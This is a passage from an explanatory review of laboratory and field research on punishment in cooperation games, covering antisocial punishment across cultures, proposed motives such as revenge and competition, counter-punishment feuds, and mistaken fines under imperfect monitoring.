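| Share of possible earnings gain achieved, with punishment | 18% | 69% |

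In the public goods game, the students contributed more once they could punish, but 11 of the 15 groups had lower net earnings. In the weakest-link game, 11 of the 14 groups earned more.

The lowest contributor's incentives help to explain the contrast. Suppose three players each give 50 tokens and the fourth gives nothing. In the public goods game, the fourth player earns 125 and the others earn 75 each. In the weakest-link game, he earns 50 and they earn nothing. If he also gives 50, everyone earns 100 in either game, so he loses 25 tokens in the first and gains 50 in the second. Because giving more already raises his earnings in the weakest-link game, a fine only has to alert him to the problem or persuade him that the others will keep contributing. He also hasn't profited at anyone's expense, so he may have less reason to expect or resent a fine.

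Punishment always came in the second half, so some of the change within each game may reflect experience. But both games followed the same order, and experience doesn't easily explain why their results diverged so sharply. Students from the same university fined higher contributors about a quarter as often when the payoffs changed, which means their readiness to punish contributors was not a fixed trait.

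### Do other experiments find the same differences?

Russia and Switzerland show a similar contrast even when the game lasts only one round, so nobody has an earlier fine to avenge. In *Reciprocity, Culture, and Human Cooperation* (2009), Gächter and Herrmann, two of the three economists behind the 16-city experiment, reported that antisocial punishment was common in their Russian samples and negligible in their Swiss ones. *The limits of self-governance when cooperators get punished* (2011), also by Gächter and Herrmann, reports a test of 566 young and mature people from urban and rural Russia. The option to punish did not raise cooperation, and people fined contributors in all four subject pools, so neither youth nor city life can be the whole explanation in Russia.

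Balliet and Van Lange (2013), in *Trust, Punishment, and Cooperation*, combined 83 effect sizes from 7,361 participants in 18 countries. They found that punishment raised cooperation more in countries where more people said that most others can be trusted, even after adjusting for wealth, democracy and several other national characteristics. The results favour the view that punishment helps most where people trust each other, because they expect others to punish free riders and accept a fine as fair. The competing view was that punishment might help most where people distrust each other, because they need an incentive to contribute.

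This is less independent support than 18 countries would suggest, because 12 of them contributed a single sample each, and ten of those samples came from the experiment by Herrmann et al. Trust alone explained 11 per cent of the variation between effects. Adding group size, the number of rounds and whether groups stayed together raised this to 38 per cent. The Russian average was close to zero, but six of the seven Russian samples played only one round, and punishment raised contributions in the ten-round game in Samara.

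Saudi Arabia and Turkey are clear exceptions. Saudi Arabia had the third-highest trust score of the 18 countries, yet punishment did not increase cooperation in Riyadh. Turkey scored highest on civic norms, but Istanbul ranked sixth of the 16 cities for antisocial punishment. Balliet and Van Lange also found signs that studies with null results were missing from the literature. Correcting for this lowered the average effect of punishment from 0.77 to 0.57 standard deviations.

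In *The behavioral mechanisms of voluntary cooperation across culturally diverse societies* (2023), Weber, Schulz and colleagues, again including Gächter, predicted more antisocial punishment in Morocco and Turkey than in the United States and Britain, but found slightly less. They recruited 388 students at universities in the four countries, who played one round without punishment and one with it, at a fee-to-fine ratio of 1:2. Punishment of free riders was about the same in the two pairs of countries.

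The option to punish still raised average contributions from 7.1 to 8.1 tokens in the American sample and from 7.9 to 10.4 in the British one, but did not significantly change them in the Moroccan and Turkish samples. Weber and colleagues trace much of the difference in cooperation to what students expected. The American and British students expected others to contribute more and to fine free riders more heavily, and they overestimated the fines. The threat of punishment can therefore raise contributions where people expect heavy fines, even if people elsewhere punish in much the same way. Expectations explain the Moroccan result better than the Turkish one, since the students in Istanbul were about as optimistic about others' contributions as the Americans.

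Retaliation can't build up in a single round, so these results don't refute the ones from ten-round games. Small initial differences in expectations could grow over repeated rounds as disappointed players fine others, who then retaliate. The Russian experiments suggest that retaliation is only part of the explanation, because people there punished contributors in single rounds too. The evidence since 2020 leaves the pattern from the 16 cities partly unexplained and makes it look less stable than it did in 2008.

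In *Exploring the Motivations for Punishment*, Bone, McAuliffe and Raihani (2016) studied online workers instead of students. One player could steal 20 cents from another, who could then pay 10 cents to take 30 cents from the first player. They compared the choices of 962 potential punishers in the United States and 176 in India. Americans seldom fined a partner who had not stolen. Indians fined honest partners far more often, and fined thieves no more often than honest partners unless the theft left the victim poorer than the thief. In that case, half of the Indians punished the thief, compared with 27 per cent of the Americans.

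India scored lower for civic norms than any country in the 16-city experiment, so the result fits the earlier link. But the Indian players punished more in general, which may explain some of their extra fines on honest partners. Refraining from stealing is also a weaker example of cooperation than paying into a common project. Bone and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell which of the many differences between the two countries, or between their online workers, produced the result.

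### Punishing generosity outside the city

*Costly Punishment Across Human Societies* (Henrich, McElreath and colleagues, 2006) tested 1,762 adults in 15 populations, including foragers in Tanzania, herders in Kenya and horticulturalists in the Amazon. In the ultimatum game, one person proposed how to divide a day's wage with another, who could reject the proposal and leave both with nothing. In a second game, one person divided a sum with another, and an onlooker could give up a fifth of their own money to fine the person who had divided it. In every population, people punished more often as the divisions became more unequal.

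The amount of punishment varied widely between societies. In five of them, fewer than 15 per cent of people rejected an offer of a tenth of the money, while in four others more than 60 per cent did. When someone kept all the money, about 28 per cent of onlookers among the Tsimane of Bolivia and the Hadza of Tanzania paid to fine that person, compared with over 90 per cent among the Gusii and Maragoli of Kenya. Populations that punished selfishness more also tended to give more in a separate game where nobody could punish.

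In six of the 14 non-student populations, people also rejected offers of more than half, and did so more often as the offers became more generous. In two of these populations, about half or more rejected an offer of the entire sum. Experiments with American and European students, the usual subjects, had shown only mild versions of this behaviour. Refusing a gift is different from fining a contributor, and people may do it to avoid owing something in return, but in both cases someone gives up money and a generous person ends up poorer.

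Punishment of selfishness, at least, seems to develop similarly across societies. *A universal human psychological response* (ASU News, 2020) describes a study of children aged 4 to 14 in six societies. The study found similarities in how children come to punish on behalf of others and in how social norms influence them.

### From a city to a country

The samples are too small to support reading the table of cities as a ranking of nations. Balliet and Van Lange list 44 students for Athens, which makes 11 groups, and 40 for Melbourne, which makes 10. One or two groups with repeated fines could noticeably change a city's average.

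Herrmann et al. had a good reason to compare only students, because differences in age and education could otherwise be mistaken for differences in culture. But students may differ from other people in their country. Henrich and colleagues point out that behaviour in such games keeps changing until people reach their mid-twenties, and they left their own student sample out of the comparisons between societies. Weber and colleagues estimate that a representative sample would need about 1,000 people per country, too many for a controlled laboratory experiment.

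Results also vary within countries. Weber and colleagues cite research showing that northern Italians expect more cooperation from others than southern Italians do, although both are about equally willing to match what others give. A sample from a single Italian city would therefore have given a misleading picture of the country. In Balliet and Van Lange's meta-analysis, the effect of punishment on cooperation in Britain ranged from −0.79 to 2.24 standard deviations, depending on the sample and the study design.

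Researchers also disagree about how much cooperation differs between societies. Gächter, Herrmann and Thöni (2010) found that cultural background influenced cooperation beyond differences between individuals and groups, particularly when people could punish. In a later and broader meta-analysis, *Cross-Cultural Variation in Cooperation*, Spadaro, Graf and colleagues found that strangers cooperated to a similar degree in all the many societies studied. They suggest that earlier research may have exaggerated the differences. These findings are easier to reconcile than they seem, because contributions in the 16 cities differed by at most 6.6 tokens without punishment, and by up to 12.3 once students could fine one another.

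## Why would anyone pay to punish a cooperator?

A player who fines a cooperator can lose money twice. In the running example, each contributor's 20 tokens bring the free rider 8 tokens a round. If he spends a token on fining one of them and she stops giving, he loses the fee now and 8 tokens in every later round. Yet antisocial punishment occurred in all 16 cities. Researchers have proposed at least six motives, with different predictions about the punisher, the target and the timing:

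| Motive | Who fines cooperators | Whom they fine | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenge | People who have received a fine | Whoever they think fined them, often a high contributor | After the first round, and most when they can find the punisher |
| Pre-emptive deterrence | Low contributors who expect a fine | High contributors, as likely punishers | From the first round, but not in the last |
| Competition for relative standing | People who want to be ahead | Whoever loses most per token of fee | Whenever the fine exceeds the fee, including the last round |
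| Resentment of people who make others look bad | Low contributors | The most generous | Most when someone is comparing the players |
| Conformity | People who accept the usual contribution as the norm | Anyone far above or below it | Most where cooperation is rare |
| Error | Anyone, especially beginners | Anyone | Less often with experience |

One person can have several of these motives. Some antisocial punishers only want the target to give more. *Understanding and Addressing Cultural Variation in Costly Antisocial Punishment* (Bryson, Mitchell and Powers) describes cases in which the lowest contributor fined the second-lowest, apparently for that reason.

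### Revenge

The 16-city experiment pointed to revenge, because players who had just been fined spent more on antisocial punishment. *Punishment Strategies across Societies* (2021) disputes this, partly using the same data. Among the eight cities with a lot of antisocial punishment and low or moderate contributions, the link between being fined and antisocial punishment was statistically significant only in Samara and Seoul. It was also significant in five cities where students seldom fined cooperators, including Boston and Zurich.

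This is a good reason to doubt that revenge explains the differences between cities, but a weaker reason to doubt that people take revenge at all. Each city had few groups, so a real effect could easily fail to reach statistical significance in any one city, and the estimated link was positive in 15 of the 16. If positive and negative results were equally likely in each city, chance would produce 15 or more positive results about once in 4,000 tries.

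The article adds a new experiment with 192 students in Haifa. Some of them (partners) stayed in the same group of four for six rounds with punishment, while others (strangers) never met the same person twice. Revenge should be less common among strangers, because they never meet their punisher again. But strangers and partners did not differ significantly in what they spent on fining cooperators, and strangers spent more on fining free riders (1.29 tokens per opportunity, against 0.72 for partners). The fines a player received in one round also did not predict how heavily that player fined cooperators in the next.

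The strangers provide only five independent observations, one per session, because everyone in a session mixed with everyone else, and five is too few to show that two rates are equal. An angry player may also punish someone who resembles the person he blames. Another analysis in *Punishment Strategies across Societies* fits revenge fairly well. In Zurich, players who had been fined in the previous round were 14 percentage points more likely to fine only cooperators. In Haifa, they were 8 points more likely to fine both high and low contributors. These comparisons don't isolate revenge either, since low contributors receive more fines and can also punish more people who contributed more than they did.

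Revenge is much easier to see when players know who fined them. In *Motivations behind Peer-to-Peer (Counter-)Punishment in Public Goods Games* (Kamei and Tabero, 2025), teams of three students made each decision together over an electronic chat, and two coders classified the reasons the teams gave. After each round of fines, teams could fine those who had just fined them. Only one type of reason, an emotional reaction to the fine, reliably predicted that they would do so.

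Revenge still can't be the whole explanation. Sylwester and colleagues note that a few players in the 16 cities fined cooperators in the first round, when they had nothing to avenge, and Russian players did so in games that lasted only one round.

### Did the threat change free riders?

*Punishment Strategies across Societies* also concludes that punishment raises cooperation mainly by encouraging contributors rather than by deterring free riders. It sorts the students in the 16 cities into four types: those who never punished, those who fined only people who gave less than they did, those who fined only people who gave as much as they did or more, and those who fined both. Contributions rose most among the first two types, who were already more generous. Most of their increase came in the first round with punishment, before anyone had received a fine.

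As with the early jump in Zurich, people may have given more because they expected fines, so the result is evidence only against the narrower idea that they have to be fined before they change. Sorting people by their behaviour in the rounds with punishment is also a problem. If a student gives nothing when nobody can punish and all 20 tokens when others can, nobody can give more than he does in the rounds with punishment, so he has no higher contributor to fine. He will probably be classed as a non-punisher or as someone who fines free riders, and his increase will look like a contributor's.

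The same overlap inflates another result in the article. Across cities, the share of punishers who fined only free riders correlated at 0.86 with a measure of how far contributions rose with punishment. Where nearly everyone gives the maximum, few people can fine someone who gave more than they did, so high contributions help produce the high share that is supposed to explain them. A fairer test would sort people by what they did when nobody could punish. Fehr and Gächter did this in Zurich, and the free riders contributed more once others could fine them. The re-analysis therefore doesn't overturn deterrence, and it is good evidence against revenge only as an explanation of why cities differ.

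### Fines on the most generous

In a group of four, researchers can hardly tell whether a punisher is targeting the most generous member or just someone more generous than himself. *Justine Effect* (Kuběna, Houdek and colleagues, 2014) therefore used groups of twelve. Its 118 participants, mostly science students in Prague, played six rounds with punishment and six without, in groups reshuffled after every round. The title comes from a novel by the Marquis de Sade about the misfortunes of a virtuous woman.

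For most of the range, people who gave more were punished less. Those third or fourth from the top were punished least, and punishment rose again above that. The highest contributors received an average of 0.31 punishment points, compared with 0.16 for others above the median. Thirty contributions that far exceeded the rest of their group drew an average of 0.47 points. This rise in punishment at the top appeared in eight of the ten groups. It was small compared with the punishment of free riders, since the average player received about 1.6 points.

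A minority of players imposed the fines. Twenty-five players at some point fined higher contributors more than lower ones and also fined someone above the median, and 15 of these fined the top contributor at least once. They gave less than other players in both versions of the game. They also fined low contributors in 98 of the 150 rounds they played, so they were not defending free riders as a group.

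This pattern rules out several simple explanations. If players had fined at random, fines would not have risen for the top contributor. A player trying to do the most damage for his money would have fined the lowest contributor instead. Each point removed a tenth of the target's earnings, and the top contributor had earned the least, so the same fee would have taken about one and a half times as much from the lowest contributor. A dislike of inequality doesn't explain the fines either, because they made the poorest member poorer.

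Reshuffling and anonymity made targeted revenge difficult, but players could still have blamed generous people in general for their fines. Kuběna and colleagues accept that they cannot rule this out, but think envy of people unlike oneself is more likely. The rise at the top is also less certain than their statistics suggest, because they treat 289 contributions as if each came from a different person, when the same players appear several times.

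### Competition for a partner

Generous people may attract fines because others look worse by comparison. The Conversation's *Why we sometimes hate the good guy* describes the complaint as "you're making the rest of us look bad", and reports that about 20 per cent of punishment falls on the most cooperative members. That figure alone is weak evidence about motives, because random fines in a group of four would fall on the top contributor 25 per cent of the time.

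Pleasant and Barclay (2018), in *Why hate the good guy?*, instead varied how much players gained from looking generous. Groups of four played five rounds in which the experimenters doubled all donations and divided them equally, and any player could anonymously pay $1 to remove $3 from another. Half the groups had a fifth member who watched and then picked one player each round for a two-person game in which that player could earn extra money. People prefer generous partners, so a player who wanted to be picked could either give more or stop others from giving so much.

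Players fined cooperators more in the watched groups than in the groups without an observer. The Association for Psychological Science's *“You’re Making Us Look Bad!” Why the Best Cooperators Sometimes Get Punished* adds that donations rose over the five rounds only in the groups without an observer. Pleasant and Barclay found that neither differences in contributions, ordinary punishment of free riders nor confusion could explain the extra fines.

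The experimenters decided which groups had an observer, so this result is better evidence of cause than the correlations between cities, but it doesn't show why players punished. A fine cannot undo a donation that the observer has already seen, so it helps the punisher only by making the target give less next time. Players who fined generous rivals as a tactic should therefore have stopped in the fifth and final round, while resentful players had no reason to stop.

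People also turn against generous group members when what they gain by it is less obvious. *No good deed goes unpunished*, a review of the social costs of generosity, describes people who refuse offers of help or dislike those who make them. In an American experiment that Sylwester and colleagues cite, participants voted to expel both the most selfish members of their group and those who gave a lot and took little.

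### Getting ahead of others

Raihani and Bshary think researchers have neglected a more general kind of competition. They see promoting cooperation as only one of several functions of punishment. A punisher who pays one token to remove three from the target gains two tokens relative to the target, whether or not the target's behavior changes. Natural selection could have favored a tendency to do this where people compete mainly with those around them.

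If punishment exists to promote cooperation, as is usually assumed, five predictions follow. Punishers should be cooperative themselves, their targets should cooperate more afterwards, and people should punish where it can still change someone's behaviour, spare cooperators, and react to harm rather than to who ends up richer. Each prediction fails in at least some experiments. People fine others in the last round, sometimes more than in earlier rounds, and they fine people who will never learn of it. In a game where one player could steal from another, victims who had all lost the same amount punished mainly when the thief ended up richer than they were.

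Much of this evidence shows that people aren't calculating how to secure future cooperation. It is weaker evidence that they are competing, since an angry person would also punish in the last round. But people in a public goods game who fine someone for contributing more than they did already earn more than their target, so a dislike of having less can't explain the fine. They can only be trying to get further ahead.

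How far a punisher gets ahead by fining a cooperator depends on the size of the group. If the free rider in the running example, who has 44 tokens, pays one token to take three from one of the contributors, who have 24 each, he ends with 43 and she ends with 21. He has gained two tokens on her but lost one to each of the other two, so his lead over the average of the three is still 20. In a group of twelve, with the same one-to-three ratio, his lead over the average would shrink. Competition is therefore most plausible as a motive in pairs or against a particular rival.

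At a ratio of 1:1, a fine gives the punisher no advantage even over the target, so a competitive player should stop. Raihani and Bshary report that antisocial punishment becomes extremely rare at that ratio. Sylwester and colleagues find the evidence more mixed. Antisocial punishment disappeared in a Swiss experiment, but Egas and Riedl (2008) found that it made up 28 per cent of punishments when fines were cheap and about 20 per cent when the fee equalled the fine. It still made up 13 per cent when punishers had to pay three times what they took, and so could only lose ground to the cooperators they fined. Raihani and Bshary cite Egas and Riedl's experiment in support of their own claim. Both readings may be defensible, because people punish less often as the price rises, so the number of antisocial punishments can fall steeply while their share stays fairly steady.

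Two other results support competition as a motive. In one experiment, players could send each other reprimands that cost nobody any money. They reprimanded free riders but not cooperators, which suggests that people who fine cooperators want to lower the cooperators' earnings more than to express disapproval. In another, punishers paid one dollar, however much they chose to take from someone who had divided a sum of money with them. Two-thirds took more than they needed to make the two players' earnings equal.

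Claessens, Atkinson and Raihani (2026), in *Individual differences in motives for costly punishment*, tried to measure how common each motive is. They gave 2,010 people in Britain and the United States six short games in which another player either stole 20p or did nothing. After the theft, the thief had less than the victim in one game, the same amount in another and more in a third. A vengeful victim should punish in all three, whereas someone who only minds having less should punish only when the thief ended up with more. The most common strategy was never to punish. Among people who did punish, choices fitted a wish for equal payoffs better than a wish to change the thief's behaviour. A wish for equal payoffs helps explain why people punish free riders, who usually earn more than others, but it doesn't explain why anyone would fine the member who has earned the least.

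### Conformity

Some people may punish whatever is unusual, including unusual generosity. About a third of the Haifa students fined both people who contributed more than they did and people who contributed less, while just 3 to 5 per cent fined only cooperators. The fines also grew with the gap between the two players' contributions, whichever player gave more. In the 16-city data, 55 per cent of students in Athens fined in both directions, compared with 10 per cent in Boston. In *Uncovering the heterogeneity behind cross-cultural variation in antisocial punishment*, Bruhin, Janizzi and Thöni (2020) applied a different statistical method to the same data and found that 17.7 per cent of students never punished and 30.3 per cent belonged to a type that fined both free riders and cooperators.

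*Punishment Strategies across Societies* uses "norm-keepers" for people who fine both those who give less than they do and those who give more, and suggests that some societies have a norm of mediocrity. That is a lot to infer from the pattern, because a player who gives half his tokens usually has some group members who give more and others who give less. Over ten rounds, he could end up in this category by fining people in anger, whatever they gave. Athens also fits the account less well than the article implies. The article's four types should cover everyone, which leaves about a quarter of the Athenian students fining only people who gave as much as they did or more.

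The prisoner's dilemma study *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* tests this more directly. In two online experiments, with 544 and 495 adults, participants met a new partner in each round, and a computer chose the partner's move. Partners cooperated in 60 per cent of rounds for some participants and 40 per cent for others, and the researchers told participants beforehand which behaviour would be more common. If people punish to enforce conformity, defectors should fine cooperators most when cooperation is rare, but they fined cooperators more when cooperation was common.

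Conformity also predicts that cooperators in a cooperative majority and defectors in a defecting majority will punish deviants equally often, but the cooperators punished them far more often. The majority still had some influence, since participants fined defectors more when defection was unusual. The researchers suggest that defectors feel more embarrassed when most people cooperate, and respond by punishing the cooperator they face.

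In the second experiment, partners could not punish, so participants had no fines to avenge or deter. Some still fined cooperators, which is evidence that neither revenge nor pre-emptive deterrence is necessary for antisocial punishment. The result is weaker evidence about conformity in groups, because a 60 per cent majority is a weak norm and a pair has no group standard to defend. The effects on antisocial punishment were also very small.

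### Error, and too little else to do

Players who fine cooperators out of confusion should do so less with practice. In an experiment described by Sylwester and colleagues, the researchers grouped people by their behavior in earlier rounds, and those who had fined cooperators kept doing so to the end. Economists also usually test participants on the rules before play begins. Misunderstanding may explain stray fines, but not why fines concentrate on the most generous players or increase when an observer is choosing a partner.

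Uncertainty can lead people to punish cooperators more, even when they understand the rules. In the online public goods games in *The cost of noise*, players could not be sure what effect a fine would have. They spent more on punishment, but more of it went to cooperators, and contributions did not increase.

The laboratory setting may also encourage people to punish. When Dutch participants could destroy a partner's money without fear of retaliation, they did so in 40 per cent of decisions, though the partner had given them no reason to. Sylwester and colleagues suggest that some people would rather do something than nothing. In an American experiment that let players reward as well as punish each other, punishment almost disappeared.

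### Which motives need human feelings?

Revenge and competition have the broadest support, with evidence from several countries and kinds of game. Resentment of generous people is consistent with the Prague results and the votes to expel, but the evidence linking it to competition for partners comes mainly from one experiment. Conformity and error explain much less of the punishment of cooperators. Pre-emptive deterrence remains largely untested, and anonymous games are poorly suited to testing it because a target who doesn't know who fined her can't recognise the fine as a warning.

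Anger, envy and embarrassment seem to drive much of this behaviour, but a player who cared only about his own earnings could also profit from some fines on cooperators. In Pleasant and Barclay's game, each dollar donated returns 50 cents to every member. If a $1 fine makes a generous rival give $2 less in the next round, the punisher loses $1 in fees and $1 in lower returns. He profits if the fine raises his expected winnings from the observer's game by more than $2. A free rider who can make himself known to a likely punisher could also profit from fining her early, if the fine deters her from fining him later.

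## When does punishment start a feud, and what if the punisher is mistaken?

Most early experiments protected punishers from reprisal by hiding their identity. Denant-Boemont, Masclet and Noussair (2007) point out in *Punishment, counterpunishment and sanction enforcement in a social dilemma experiment* that this was true of all the best-known studies in which fines raised contributions. Nicklisch and Wolff (2010) observe that in most everyday situations, one punishment can follow another. A target who knows who fined her can fine back, the first punisher can respond, and anyone who foresees this may prefer not to punish. Mistakes add to the problem, because a contributor who is wrongly fined for free riding has a legitimate grievance.

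### When targets can answer

Nikiforakis added a third stage to Fehr and Gächter's game. Players learned who had fined them and could pay to fine those players in return. Nobody else could punish at this stage, so players could not avoid retaliation by delaying a first fine until then.

Nikiforakis (2004), *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games*, is an early version of the study, with 84 students at Royal Holloway, University of London. Strangers contributed an average of 3.6 of their 20 tokens when nobody could punish. They averaged 6.8, 2.5 and 5.8 in the three sessions where targets could punish back, and 10.4 in the single control session where targets could not. The draft gives 3.8 as the overall average with counter-punishment, but its three session figures average 5.0. With either average, counter-punishment removed most of the increase in contributions that punishment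 produced.

Targets retaliated after only about a quarter of the 136 fines in those sessions. More than half of the retaliatory fines equalled the original fine, and 13 per cent exceeded it. Much of the damage came from players holding back from fining others. The published version, *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games* (Nikiforakis, 2008), reports that cooperators became less willing to punish free riders, and that groups earned less than groups with no punishment. Contributions were still somewhat higher than without punishment, according to the summary in *Counter-Punishment, Communication, and Cooperation among Partners* (Andrighetto, Brandts and colleagues, 2016).

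Denant-Boemont and colleagues separated revenge from other uses of a second punishment stage by changing what players could see. They ran 20 rounds with 120 students in Rennes, in fixed groups of four whose labels changed every round:

| Punishment stages and information | Average contribution (of 20) | Points each player assigned per round |
|---|---|---|
| One stage | 15.5 | 1.5 |
| Two stages, players see only fines on others | 16.2 | 1.0 |
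| Two stages, players see every fine | 10.6 | 1.0 |
| Two stages, players see only fines on themselves | 7.2 | 1.1 |
| Five stages, players see every fine | 9.9 | 4.1 |

Contributions were lowest when players knew who had fined them but nothing else about the fines. Groups in that condition earned 19.9 tokens per player, about what they would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished. They assigned fewer punishment points than groups with a single punishment stage, although they had far more free riding to punish. Counter-punishment also discouraged the heaviest punishers. For each point they received in the second stage, they assigned about half a point less in the first stage of the next round.

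A second stage can also help cooperation, because players can use it to fine people who punish contributors or who leave punishing to others. Unlike Fu, Ji and colleagues, Denant-Boemont and colleagues found that players who had punished less than average received more fines. Contributions were higher where such fines were possible, but there were only six groups per condition, so the increase could be due to chance. Players who could not see who had fined them seem to have guessed, since they targeted members who had fined others heavily. Five of the six groups in that condition still gave more than 85 per cent of their tokens, so these guesses did little harm.

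With five stages, earnings per player were negative in the early rounds and stayed below 20 tokens throughout. Players also assigned many more points in the last stage, when nobody could retaliate, and some had apparently waited until then to punish.

Retaliation does not always undo cooperation. It did not in the experiment by Fu and colleagues, and Andrighetto and colleagues did not find lower contributions in their own groups, which could counter-punish, than in earlier groups, which could not. Because those groups came from separate experiments, the comparison is weaker than the one in Rennes, where only the punishment rules differed.

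### The price of a feud

In one round in Rennes, the members of a group gave 12, 8, 12 and 0 tokens. A member who had given 12 assigned five points to the free rider, who answered with one. The punisher came back with three, the free rider with two, and the punisher with two more. The table applies the same sequence to the running example, in which three players give 20 tokens and the fourth gives nothing, at a fee-to-fine ratio of 1:3:

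| | Punisher's tokens | Free rider's tokens | Group's net earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any fine | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| She assigns 5 points | 19 | 29 | 96 |
| He answers with 1 | 16 | 28 | 92 |
| She assigns 3 | 13 | 19 | 80 |
| He assigns 2 | 7 | 17 | 72 |
| She assigns 2 | 5 | 11 | 64 |

The first fine costs the group 20 tokens, and the exchange that follows costs 32 more. The group ends with less than the 80 tokens it would have had if nobody had contributed. If the free rider gives everything from then on, the group needs five rounds to recover its losses, compared with two if he had accepted the first fine. At every step, the player who assigns the points loses less than the player who receives them, so someone who compares himself only with his opponent can see each move as a success while both get poorer.

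A long game might give groups time to recover. *In the long-run we are all dead* (Engelmann and Nikiforakis, 2012) tested this over 30 rounds in Melbourne, with ten fixed groups in each of three conditions. In the first, players could not punish. In the second, each round had a single punishment stage, and players got new identification numbers every round. In the third, players kept their numbers, and each round continued with further punishment stages as long as someone punished and players had money left to punish.

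Contributions averaged 5.2 tokens without punishment, 13.5 with a single stage of punishment and 12.6 with open-ended punishment. Earnings per player in the last 15 rounds were 22.7, 27.7 and 24.3 tokens respectively. Only the groups with a single stage earned significantly more than those that could not punish. The difference in earnings between the two kinds of punishment could be due to chance, so the experiment is better evidence that open-ended punishment failed to raise earnings than that it did worse than a single stage. In the open-ended groups, where players could retaliate, spending on punishment did not decline. These groups never reached the stable cooperation, with little spent on punishment, that Gächter, Renner and Sefton had observed in their 50-round games.

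One of the Melbourne groups had reached full contribution by round 18. In round 19, one member gained 6.6 tokens by giving only 9 while the others gave 20. Another member assigned him 27 punishment points, which cost her nearly everything she had earned in the round and took 81 tokens from him. In the next round everyone gave 20 again, but he assigned her ten points, and the two kept fining each other heavily until round 24. The group contributed fully during the feud, so its contributions alone would not have revealed the conflict.

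### Feuds that people avoid

Open-ended punishment does not usually lead to a long exchange. Nikiforakis and Engelmann (2011), in *Altruistic punishment and the threat of feuds*, used nearly the same design for ten rounds, with a ratio of 1:2, and found that participants took care not to start feuds. Fehl, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2012), in *I Dare You to Punish Me*, note that only about 7 per cent of groups in that experiment had enough punishment stages for a feud to be possible.

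The low figure understates the harm that the threat of feuds can do. When players kept their identification numbers, so that a feud could carry over into later rounds, they punished free riders much less. Their contributions and earnings gradually fell behind those of groups in which nobody could take revenge. The effect on earnings is less certain than the effect on punishment, because *Feuds in the Laboratory* (Nikiforakis and Engelmann, 2008), an earlier version of the study, found no significant difference in total earnings.

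Counting feuds is therefore a poor way to measure the harm that retaliation does. A feud involves heavy spending on fines, sometimes alongside high contributions. When people avoid a feud by not punishing free riders, they spend little on fines, but contributions tend to decline. A group with no free riders also spends little on fines, so an observer has to look at contributions as well as fines to tell the two cases apart.

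People hold back outside the laboratory too. Balafoutas and Nikiforakis (2012), in *Norm enforcement in the city*, found that only a minority of passengers in the main subway station in Athens punished people who broke social norms. Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Rockenbach (2016), in *Altruistic punishment does not increase with the severity of norm violations in the field*, found that worse violations did not draw more punishment, while concern about retaliation grew. This weakens deterrence where a group most needs it. In the public goods game, fines must rise with every token withheld to deter free-riding, but people who most fear the worst offenders will tend to fine them less.

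The threat of punishment can still deter people, at least briefly, when others have become less willing to punish. *Third-party punishment and counter-punishment in one-shot interactions* (Balafoutas, Grechenig and Nikiforakis, 2014) describes a three-person game in which an onlooker could fine a player who had taken money from someone else. When that player could punish the onlooker in return, onlookers became about 80 per cent less willing to punish, yet players behaved no more selfishly. Players apparently did not foresee how much less willing onlookers would be. The game lasted one round, so they had no chance to learn that the threat was mostly empty.

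### Which fines draw an answer

Fehl and colleagues studied who starts feuds and why. They put 96 biology students into groups of four and 42 into pairs. Each student chose whether to contribute €1, and the experimenters multiplied the contributions by 1.6 and divided them equally, which makes the game for pairs a prisoner's dilemma. Five rounds of punishment followed, in which a fine cost the punisher a third of what it took from the target. Players could see who fined whom, identified by alias. The students then moved to a new group or partner and played again. The researchers counted a vendetta whenever one player fined another, the target fined back, and the first player fined again in consecutive rounds.

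There were 71 vendettas in the groups and only 12 in the prisoner's dilemma, or about one per group per game compared with 0.11 per pair. But a group of four contains six pairs, so the rate for any two group members was about 0.16, not much higher than in the prisoner's dilemma. Students in the prisoner's dilemma also had to spend at least 50 cents to punish, whereas group members could spend as little as 10, and about four in five students in the pairs contributed from the start. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that groups are inherently more quarrelsome than pairs, although group members do have more people to quarrel with.

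When a contributor fined a non-contributor in the first punishment round, a vendetta followed in 23 per cent of 106 cases. One followed about half the time when a non-contributor fined a contributor, or when both players had made the same choice. Larger fines also drew larger fines in return. Once a vendetta had started, players reacted mainly to the latest fine and less to what the other had contributed. Nearly half of the vendettas ended only because the punishment rounds ran out.

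Students who took part in vendettas finished with an average of €10.44, compared with €17.05 for those who never did. Some of this difference probably comes from fines that free riders would have received anyway. Contributions in the groups still rose, from 48 per cent in the first game to 72 per cent in the third. A few students seem to have guessed when the last punishment round would come and saved large fines for it.

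A target may also retaliate because she doubts the punisher's motives. Munoz and Nikiforakis (2023), in *Experimental evidence shows that ulterior motive attribution drives counter-punishment*, found that targets were 66 per cent more likely to retaliate against a fine from the person they had wronged than against an identical fine from an uninvolved third party. Most fines in a public goods game come from people who have lost money to the free rider, so even a fair fine can look like revenge.

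Sometimes the two sides disagree about what is fair. Suppose four group members have 20 tokens each, and two of them receive 0.5 tokens for every token in the project while the other two receive 0.3. If everyone gives all 20 tokens, the first two earn 40 each and the others earn 24. One reasonable rule is that all should give the same amount. Another is that all should earn the same, which they would if the first two gave 20 and the others gave about 8.6. A member who gives 8.6 under the second rule thinks she has done her share, but someone who follows the first will regard her as a free rider. If he fines her, she will see the fine as an attack on a cooperator.

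Nikiforakis, Noussair and Wilkening (2012), in *Normative conflict and feuds*, created this kind of conflict by letting group members benefit unequally from the project. Punishment in these groups was much more likely to provoke counter-punishment and start a feud than in groups whose members benefited equally. The possibility of a feud kept contributions up, but the cost of feuding used up the whole gain. When people dispute the rule itself, stronger punishment helps each side enforce its own version.

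### Fining the wrong person

Punishers in all these experiments knew exactly what everyone had contributed. *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment* (Ambrus and Greiner, 2012) introduced errors into a long public goods game, so that a contributor had a 10 per cent chance of looking like a free rider to the others. With accurate information, more severe punishment raised average net earnings. With errors, standard punishment left groups significantly worse off than no punishment, even in the long run. Severe punishment left them about as well off as no punishment, because the extra cooperation made up for the cost of the fines.

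In *Punishment despite reasonable doubt*, Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni (2010) likewise found much more misdirected punishment when players could not see contributions accurately. Punishment then supported cooperation less, and sometimes harmed it. Mistaken fines on contributors often count as antisocial punishment, so poor information can produce antisocial punishment even among people all trying to enforce the same norm.

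The running example shows why errors are so expensive. Suppose that players give either 20 tokens or nothing, that free riders never escape notice, and that the group assigns a fixed number of points to anyone who appears to have given nothing. Free riding still gains a player 12 tokens. But a contributor now expects some fines too, and only the difference between her expected fine and the free rider's can deter him. If her chance of looking like a free rider is e, and the fine is F, deterrence requires:

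(1 − e) × F > 12

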